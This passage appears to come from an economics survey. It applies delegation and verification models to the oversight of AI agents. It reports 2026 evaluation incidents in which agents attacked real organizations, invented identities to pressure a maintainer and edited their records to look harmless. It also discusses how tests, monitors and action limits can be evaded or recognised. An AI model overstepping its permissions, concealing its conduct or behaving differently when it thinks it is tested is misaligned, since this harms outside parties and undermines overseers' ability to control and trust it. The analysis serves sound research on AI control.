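Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, study how to combine a free signal with a costly check when the agent always wants the same decision. For instance, a judge sees the evidence from a pretrial investigation and can hold a trial to learn whether the defendant is guilty. In the best procedure, the judge acquits without a trial if the evidence is favourable enough. Otherwise, the judge convicts unless the defendant appeals, and holds a trial after every appeal.

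Kattwinkel and Knoepfle prove that, under the best procedure, the principal gains nothing by keeping her signal secret from the agent, though this can fail if the signal itself lowers the value to her of the decision the agent wants. In their example, the principal is a judge who wants to acquit every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, and her evidence points the right way two thirds of the time. If defendants know the evidence and she acquits the guilty at the same rate whatever it shows, she must hold a trial after half of all innocent pleas. If they don't know it, she can hold trials only when the evidence points to guilt, which halves the expected cost of trials. Even if defendants know the evidence, she can make the same saving by acquitting guilty defendants more often when it favours them and less often when it doesn't.

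Like the flood caretaker, the defendant in their model starts the check because he wants to overturn a default decision. With the hidden crack, the caretaker wants the default, so he has no reason to start the check and the alarm has to trigger it.

### Paying for honesty

The models so far exclude payments that depend on what the agent says. Kolotilin and Li (2020), in *Relational Communication*, allow voluntary payments between an adviser and a decision maker who meet repeatedly. The size and direction of the bias may vary with the state. The adviser can make his messages credible by paying more for those that move the decision his way.

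For the caretaker who always wants £1,000 too much, suppose that the landlord spends exactly what he reports and that a report of m costs him 0.2m, measured in the same units as his loss. He then chooses m to minimize

(m − θ − 0.1)² + 0.2m,

which is smallest at m = θ, so he reports the truth. For a varying bias, the payment must rise at the rate of 2b(θ) and fall where the bias is negative. The money isn't wasted, because the landlord can return its average as a fixed sum agreed in advance. Kolotilin and Li prove that payments can support full disclosure even if neither party cares about the future.

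Kolotilin and Li look for arrangements that maximize the two parties' joint payoff, so the landlord should compromise between her wishes and the caretaker's. The remaining difficulty is that she makes the decision and is tempted to follow her own wishes instead. The threat of losing his cooperation can hold her to a small compromise, but not always to a large one. In states where it can't, vaguer messages may help, but only if her ideal action changes more than twice as fast with the state as the jointly best action does.

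In one of their examples, an advocate always wants looser gun laws than a politician who follows the voters. The advocate withholds information when loosening is least popular, because the politician would react too strongly to it. With a constant bias and quadratic payoffs, vagueness never helps, which is the opposite of the result without payments.

Kolotilin and Li also find that giving the decision maker public information generally makes the relationship worse. The adviser could already credibly report anything it reveals, and it weakens the threat of leaving the decision maker uninformed. The sensor helps the landlord because the caretaker's reports about the crack are not credible. Their model doesn't cover the crack because it assumes that both parties' ideal actions rise with the state.

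A different payment can still work there. Suppose that admitting to the crack would add k to the caretaker's loss. He will report it if the reward R for doing so is larger than k. He won't make false reports if R is below 1, because the landlord responds to a report by spending £20,000, which in an ordinary year is at least £10,000 more than the caretaker wants. The landlord can offer more if a surveyor confirms each reported crack. However, the caretaker may let cracks develop to collect the reward.

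### Making some choices unpleasant

A principal who can't use payments may still be able to use money burning, by requiring long forms or a delay for some choices. Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives*, show that money burning can be part of the best contract, with bureaucratic procedures as their leading example. This can still be true when the principal can also pay the agent based on his action, subject to a restriction on those payments. Amador and Bagwell (2020), in *Money burning in the theory of delegation*, give sufficient conditions for the best contract to include money burning.

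Whether paperwork works better than a cap depends on who bears its burden. Suppose it imposes a burden of 0.2 on the caretaker for every £10,000 he spends and none on the landlord. He then spends exactly what the building needs, which is better for her than any cap. But his burden averages 0.1, and if she has to raise his wage by that much to keep him, she loses more than ten times what she loses under the £9,000 cap.

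When divergence is rare, a burden on large budgets is a poor substitute for a cap in the original flood example, because the cap already reduces her loss almost to zero. In the concealment example the burden does harm, because it gives the caretaker another reason to report a crack as an ordinary year. A burden on ordinary budgets would discourage concealment, but he would bear it in 99 years out of 100, whereas a reward for reporting a crack would be due in only one.

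### Counterparts for an AI agent

The escape clause has the closest counterpart in the oversight of AI agents. Developers can restrict an agent to certain tools and files and let it request wider access, which a person or a separate system reviews. The reviewer must be able to establish the facts without relying on the agent's account, or the review is only another round of advice. This procedure covers an agent that wants to exceed its permissions, but an agent that conceals a problem while staying within them would submit no request. Developers would therefore also need to inspect the agent's work without waiting for a request, guided where possible by monitoring that the agent cannot alter.

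Payments and burdens are harder to apply to AI systems. Deducting computing time from a limited budget could discourage some actions, but only if the system's behaviour responds to the deduction. Rewards during training do shape behaviour, but the developer assigns them to outcomes it can evaluate, so the problem of checking returns. The exchange that Kolotilin and Li describe also requires an adviser with something of its own to pay with, and it is unclear what an AI system could use.

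## Does the misalignment of AI systems fit these models?

Whether a developer should rely on a cap, an escape clause or unannounced inspections depends on the AI system's bias function, which describes where, how far and how often the system departs from what the developer wants. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often systems depart from it, but much less idea of how far, and the measured rates depend heavily on the design of the tests.

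### Rates and their denominators

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran AI agents through a hacking exercise on simulated networks. It gave them open internet access and turned off the filters developers normally use to block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

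Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, over nine runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organization's systems. The incidents involved six runs, according to Anthropic's account as quoted by Willison (2026). A later scan of 481 million transcripts brought the count to four incidents (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

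| Test | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 runs | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 run | 35 runs | 1 in 35 |
| AISI, the other five models | none | 44 runs | none seen |
| Anthropic, first review | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider scan | 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

Most of the spread comes from the tests. Any rate of this kind is a product:

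rate = Pr(the agent can do harm) × Pr(it does so, given that it can).

AISI gave every agent access to the live internet, whereas Anthropic meant to give its models none. All the incidents Anthropic found took place in environments built by one outside firm, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. A model that attacked every real system it could reach would still look harmless in Anthropic's count if it could reach one in only a few runs. Extending the search from 141,006 runs to 481 million transcripts lowered the apparent rate of incidents about 5,000-fold, but in most of the added transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to attack a real system.

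AISI's figures have the opposite problem, because its settings made misbehaviour easier than ordinary use would. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, though AISI notes that agents went out of bounds in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts, files and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs therefore provide less evidence than nine independent runs would, and AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

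The landlord needs both the rate and the size of the divergence for her calculation, and none of these counts measures the size. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it reports that in several cases only human vigilance kept the AI from succeeding.

### Overreach, concealment and what a search can find

Almost all the cases in these counts are overreach. The developer wanted a solved exercise, and the agent attacked outsiders to get one. Limiting the agent's actions suits this kind of divergence, and AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access.

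The same record includes concealment, which came after the overreach. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The models treat overreach and concealment as separate cases, each with its own states. Here, the overreach created the state in which concealment became useful.

The searches were also better at finding overreach than concealment. AISI noticed the incident because its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and only then reviewed all the runs. Anthropic's review looked for models that had reached the internet. Both searches could have missed an agent that found a serious fault, left it out of its report and otherwise behaved normally, so the low number of concealment cases is weak evidence that concealment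 is rare.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the landlord watches a caretaker for n years, each drawn independently from the years he will face later, and sees no divergence. If he diverges with probability p each year, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that she cannot reject at the 95 per cent level makes this chance equal to 0.05, which gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

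If a divergence is £50,000, or 5 in her units, full freedom is as bad as the fixed decision when p × 25 = 1/12, which is a rate of one year in 300. She needs about 900 years without a divergence to push the upper bound on p below that rate. For a divergence of size M in her units, she needs about 36M² such years.

| Size of divergence | Rate at which freedom is no better than the fixed decision | Clean trials needed |
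|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 1 in 3 | 8 |
| £50,000 | 1 in 300 | 900 |
| £500,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 |
| £5 million | 1 in 3 million | 9 million |

The table also shows that limiting a system's actions reduces the number of trials needed to test it. If a limit keeps every error below £5,000, eight clean trials are enough, down from 900. A developer who cannot run millions of trials can restrict the system's actions until the number she can run is sufficient.

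AISI's five other models had 44 clean runs in total. Even if the runs were independent and the models interchangeable, the upper bound on their rate would be nearly 7 per cent, higher than the rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A caretaker who diverges one year in 900 is well worth trusting with full freedom, yet he has only a 37 per cent chance of meeting the 900-trial standard, which requires 900 years without a lapse. If the landlord allows one lapse, she needs about 1,420 years to establish the same bound on how often he diverges.

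She may also not need 95 per cent confidence. If she minimizes her expected loss and starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, her average estimate of the rate after n clean years is 1/(n + 2), and about 300 clean years are enough. That works only if she knows how large the divergence could be. If it might be £500,000 instead of £50,000, she needs a hundred times as many clean years under either standard.

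Staging the dangerous states takes far less time than waiting for them. If floods come one year in 100 and the caretaker can diverge only then, the landlord needs to know only that he misbehaves in fewer than a third of floods. Eight staged floods would show that, whereas the landlord would wait about 900 years for nine real ones. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, works the same way, but it depends on the testers thinking of the right states.

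### Learning from near misses

The 3/n bound uses only whether the agent failed each trial. Language models can be measured in more detail, because the same prompt can produce different answers each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test, but it is still closer to failing than most prompts.

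Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. Each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 elicits the behaviour 0.01 per cent of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 0.1 per cent of the time, the negative logarithm has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 would elicit the behaviour about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2 per cent.

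They fitted this line to the ten highest probabilities in small samples and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. In tests of misuse, where users sought instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all sample sizes. The forecasts of the highest probability were too low about a third of the time, which is the worse kind of error for a developer.

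A second set of tests is closer to misalignment. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 different background instructions for a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. One answer to each question showed power-seeking, resistance to being taken offline, or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it acts freely.

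In these tests, the probability of misbehaviour was small across many prompts and rose in an orderly way towards the worst ones. It did not jump from impossible in ordinary cases to certain in a few rare ones. A probability of divergence for each state therefore describes such a system better than a bias function with a sudden jump.

The forecasts depend on measuring near misses, but an agent that behaves perfectly until it meets a particular trigger, such as a flaw it created, produces none.

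### When a test state is not a deployment state

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same source, and they did not study cases where this is false. They point out that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may put it to new uses. The 3/n bound needs the same assumption, so a thousand trials without a failure do not bound the failure rate during a flood if none of the trials included a flood.

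Recognition is harder to deal with. Suppose that an agent behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, which happens with probability r, and otherwise behaves as it would in deployment. Only a fraction 1 − r of the trials then carries information, and the upper bound becomes

3/((1 − r)n).

If the agent recognizes nine tests in ten, 900 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 90 trials it doesn't recognize, so the landlord needs 9,000. The number needed grows without limit as r, the share of tests the agent recognizes, approaches one.

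In the 2026 incidents, models also made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated ones. Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how three models responded to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that the attack would be real, then went back to assuming it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

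Tests are more informative when an agent cannot tell them from deployment, since its behaviour in them should then carry over. Chen and colleagues built on this idea in 2024, in work that Fudenberg and Liang summarize. The principal mixes tests with real tasks and never reveals which is which. If the AI has imperfect recall and she can run enough tests, misaligned systems eventually reveal themselves, and the risk of detection deters the rest from misbehaving, so she does as well as she could with an aligned system. The 2026 cases suggest, however, that a model kept uncertain in this way may mistake a real task for a test and do harm it would otherwise have avoided.

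### Delegating when the bias is unknown

Two recent models address AI directly and do not require the principal to know the agent's goals. In Herrmann and colleagues' model, the principal assigns probabilities to a finite set of states. The agent's beliefs and utility function may differ from state to state, and in each state it chooses the available act that maximizes its own expected utility.

Rare divergence is a special case of this set-up. Herrmann and colleagues prove that universal delegation, meaning delegation whatever the options, requires near-perfect alignment. They take a group of states throughout which the agent's beliefs and goals are the same, but where the principal would choose one act and the agent prefers another. They then construct two new acts that differ only in those states. Offered these two, the agent picks the one that is worse for the principal, and its good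 judgement elsewhere cannot compensate because the acts have identical results there. Any such group with a positive probability, however small, rules out universal delegation.

The construction works only if such tailor-made acts are available. In one of the paper's examples they are unavailable because every decision is a bet on rain. The agent is too cautious. It puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent when rain is certain and at 40 per cent when rain is impossible. The principal thinks rain and no rain equally likely. If she knew what the agent knew, she would disagree with many of its choices, but for every such bet she does at least as well by letting it choose as by choosing herself.

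For cases like this, Herrmann and colleagues propose a score that treats each problem as a bet the agent accepts or refuses. It adds up the losses from wrong choices, weighted by size and probability, and subtracts the gains from right ones. The principal compares her own score on the problems she would face with the agent's score on the problems within its reach, which may be better or worse than hers.

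Another of their examples shows that delegating to a better-informed agent can be a bad choice. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one value that is not in the box, but he values opening at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, Alice gets 1.92 if Bob decides. If he shared her goals, his information would raise her average to 2.33. His misalignment lowers her average by 0.42, slightly more than the 0.33 that his information would add.

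Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that a principal could learn whether to delegate by repeatedly trying both options. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning rule settled on the right choice, and did so reliably when results varied little between trials. Agents that diverge rarely but by a lot produce a long series of good results and then an enormous loss, so the method is least reliable for these agents. Herrmann and colleagues warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

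### An AI that is either friend or foe

Fudenberg and Liang's designer must choose which patient attributes to reveal before she knows whether the AI is aligned with her or opposed to her. Each choice gives her a best-case payoff, if the AI is helpful and the attributes turn out to be as useful as possible, and a worst-case payoff, if the AI is hostile and the attributes turn out as badly as possible. Three choices matter for the treatment that 40 per cent of patients need.

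| Share of patients the attribute singles out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the probability of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |

The middle row is a hedge. To have the larger group treated, a hostile AI would have to report that at least half of that group needs treatment. When the larger group contains more than 80 per cent of patients, this would mean that more than 40 per cent of all patients need treatment, which the designer knows to be false. The AI can therefore misdirect treatment only within the small group. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the hedge offers no special advantage, and the designer should give the AI full scope if it is more likely friendly than hostile, and none if it is more likely hostile.

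She can do better if she can also choose how much an attribute could reveal. Suppose that 25 per cent of patients need treatment and a hostile AI is as likely as a friendly one. In the basic model, the AI is worth nothing to her. Under Fudenberg and Liang's formula, she picks an attribute that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never lower the chance of need below about 13 per cent. A friendly AI uses it to identify a group, about 13 per cent of all patients, in which everyone needs treatment. A hostile AI can mislead her into treating an equally large group, but about 13 per cent of that group need treatment anyway. Her average payoff is 0.018, a small gain. Their main recommendation follows the same pattern, which is to single out rare groups with a high need for treatment and pool everyone else.

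In this model, an AI either always agrees with the designer or always opposes her. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated interaction for future work. Their worst-case figures still apply to a partly aligned system, since it cannot do more damage than one that always opposes her. The advice to give the AI influence only over rare groups with unusual needs is less secure, because developers have tested those cases least. If a system behaves well on common cases and badly on uncommon ones, this policy lets it decide only where it is least reliable.

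Both models replace a known bias function with probabilities. The designer has to specify the chance that the AI is hostile, and Herrmann and colleagues' principal needs a probability for every combination of beliefs and goals the agent might have. A short record of clean trials isn't enough to determine these probabilities. Without them, the designer or principal has only worst-case rules, which can greatly lower her payoff when the danger is concealment.

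### Assumptions that may fail

The classical results assume that the principal knows the bias function, and much of the newer work on algorithms does too. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu 2024), a principal designs a prediction algorithm and decides when to delegate the decision to a human expert. The expert's preferences may depend on the state in any way, but everyone knows them. Delegation helps exactly when the expert's private information could lead to either decision and the principal would make the same choice as he does if she saw that information. She can identify these cases only because she knows his preferences, and Xu regards estimating experts' biases as a promising extension.

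With AI, the principal's own preferences, which help define the bias b(θ), may be uncertain too. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, contrast the usual economic problem, in which both parties' goals are given, with the problem of providing an AI system with goals. The principal has to work out what she wants and convey it, and the system has to turn it into actions. Misalignment can arise at any of these steps. A landlord who has never imagined a flood may have no settled view of what she would want spent after one, and then b(θ) is undefined in the states that matter.

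The assumption that the agent knows the state is also doubtful, as the three Claude models show. Opus 4.7's conduct looks like bias, since it recognized the facts and carried on. Mythos 5's looks at least partly like an error about the state. Losses alone don't distinguish bias from error, because an unbiased caretaker who misreads a gauge and overspends by £50,000 costs the landlord as much as a biased one who overspends by the same amount. A cap limits the damage in both cases. Giving the agent better information helps only with error, and promising to follow its advice helps with neither. AISI says it is still uncertain how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

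The models also assume that the agent has stable preferences, so it always makes the same choice from the same menu in the same state. Language models, however, answer the same prompt differently from one sample to the next. Herrmann and colleagues concede that AI systems built on neural networks may have cyclic or context-dependent preferences. They defend their assumption as a benchmark, arguing that if universal delegation is hard to justify with a perfectly consistent agent, it will be harder with an inconsistent one. This argument works for their impossibility result, but it doesn't carry over to the best permitted sets, because a gap in the permitted set helps only if the agent switches from the lower action to the higher one at the predicted state. Further training may also change a system's bias function, so one version's clean record can't be assumed to hold for the next.

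Finally, a permitted set restrains the agent only if something enforces it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledge that, in several organizations' tests in 2026, AI agents acted on outside systems that the agents' operators had meant to keep out of reach or had not expected them to target.

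With the £9,950 cap, the landlord's loss from the flood caretaker was about 0.00000008. If the bank lets an oversized payment through in 1 per cent of flood years, she loses another 0.01 × 0.01 × 25 = 0.0025, about 30,000 times as much. The unreliable cap is still far better than the fixed decision, and remains so until it fails in about a third of floods. But nearly all of her loss now depends on how reliable the bank is, and she can't learn that from ordinary years, when the caretaker never asks for more than £9,900. To find out, she has to submit a payment that the bank should refuse.
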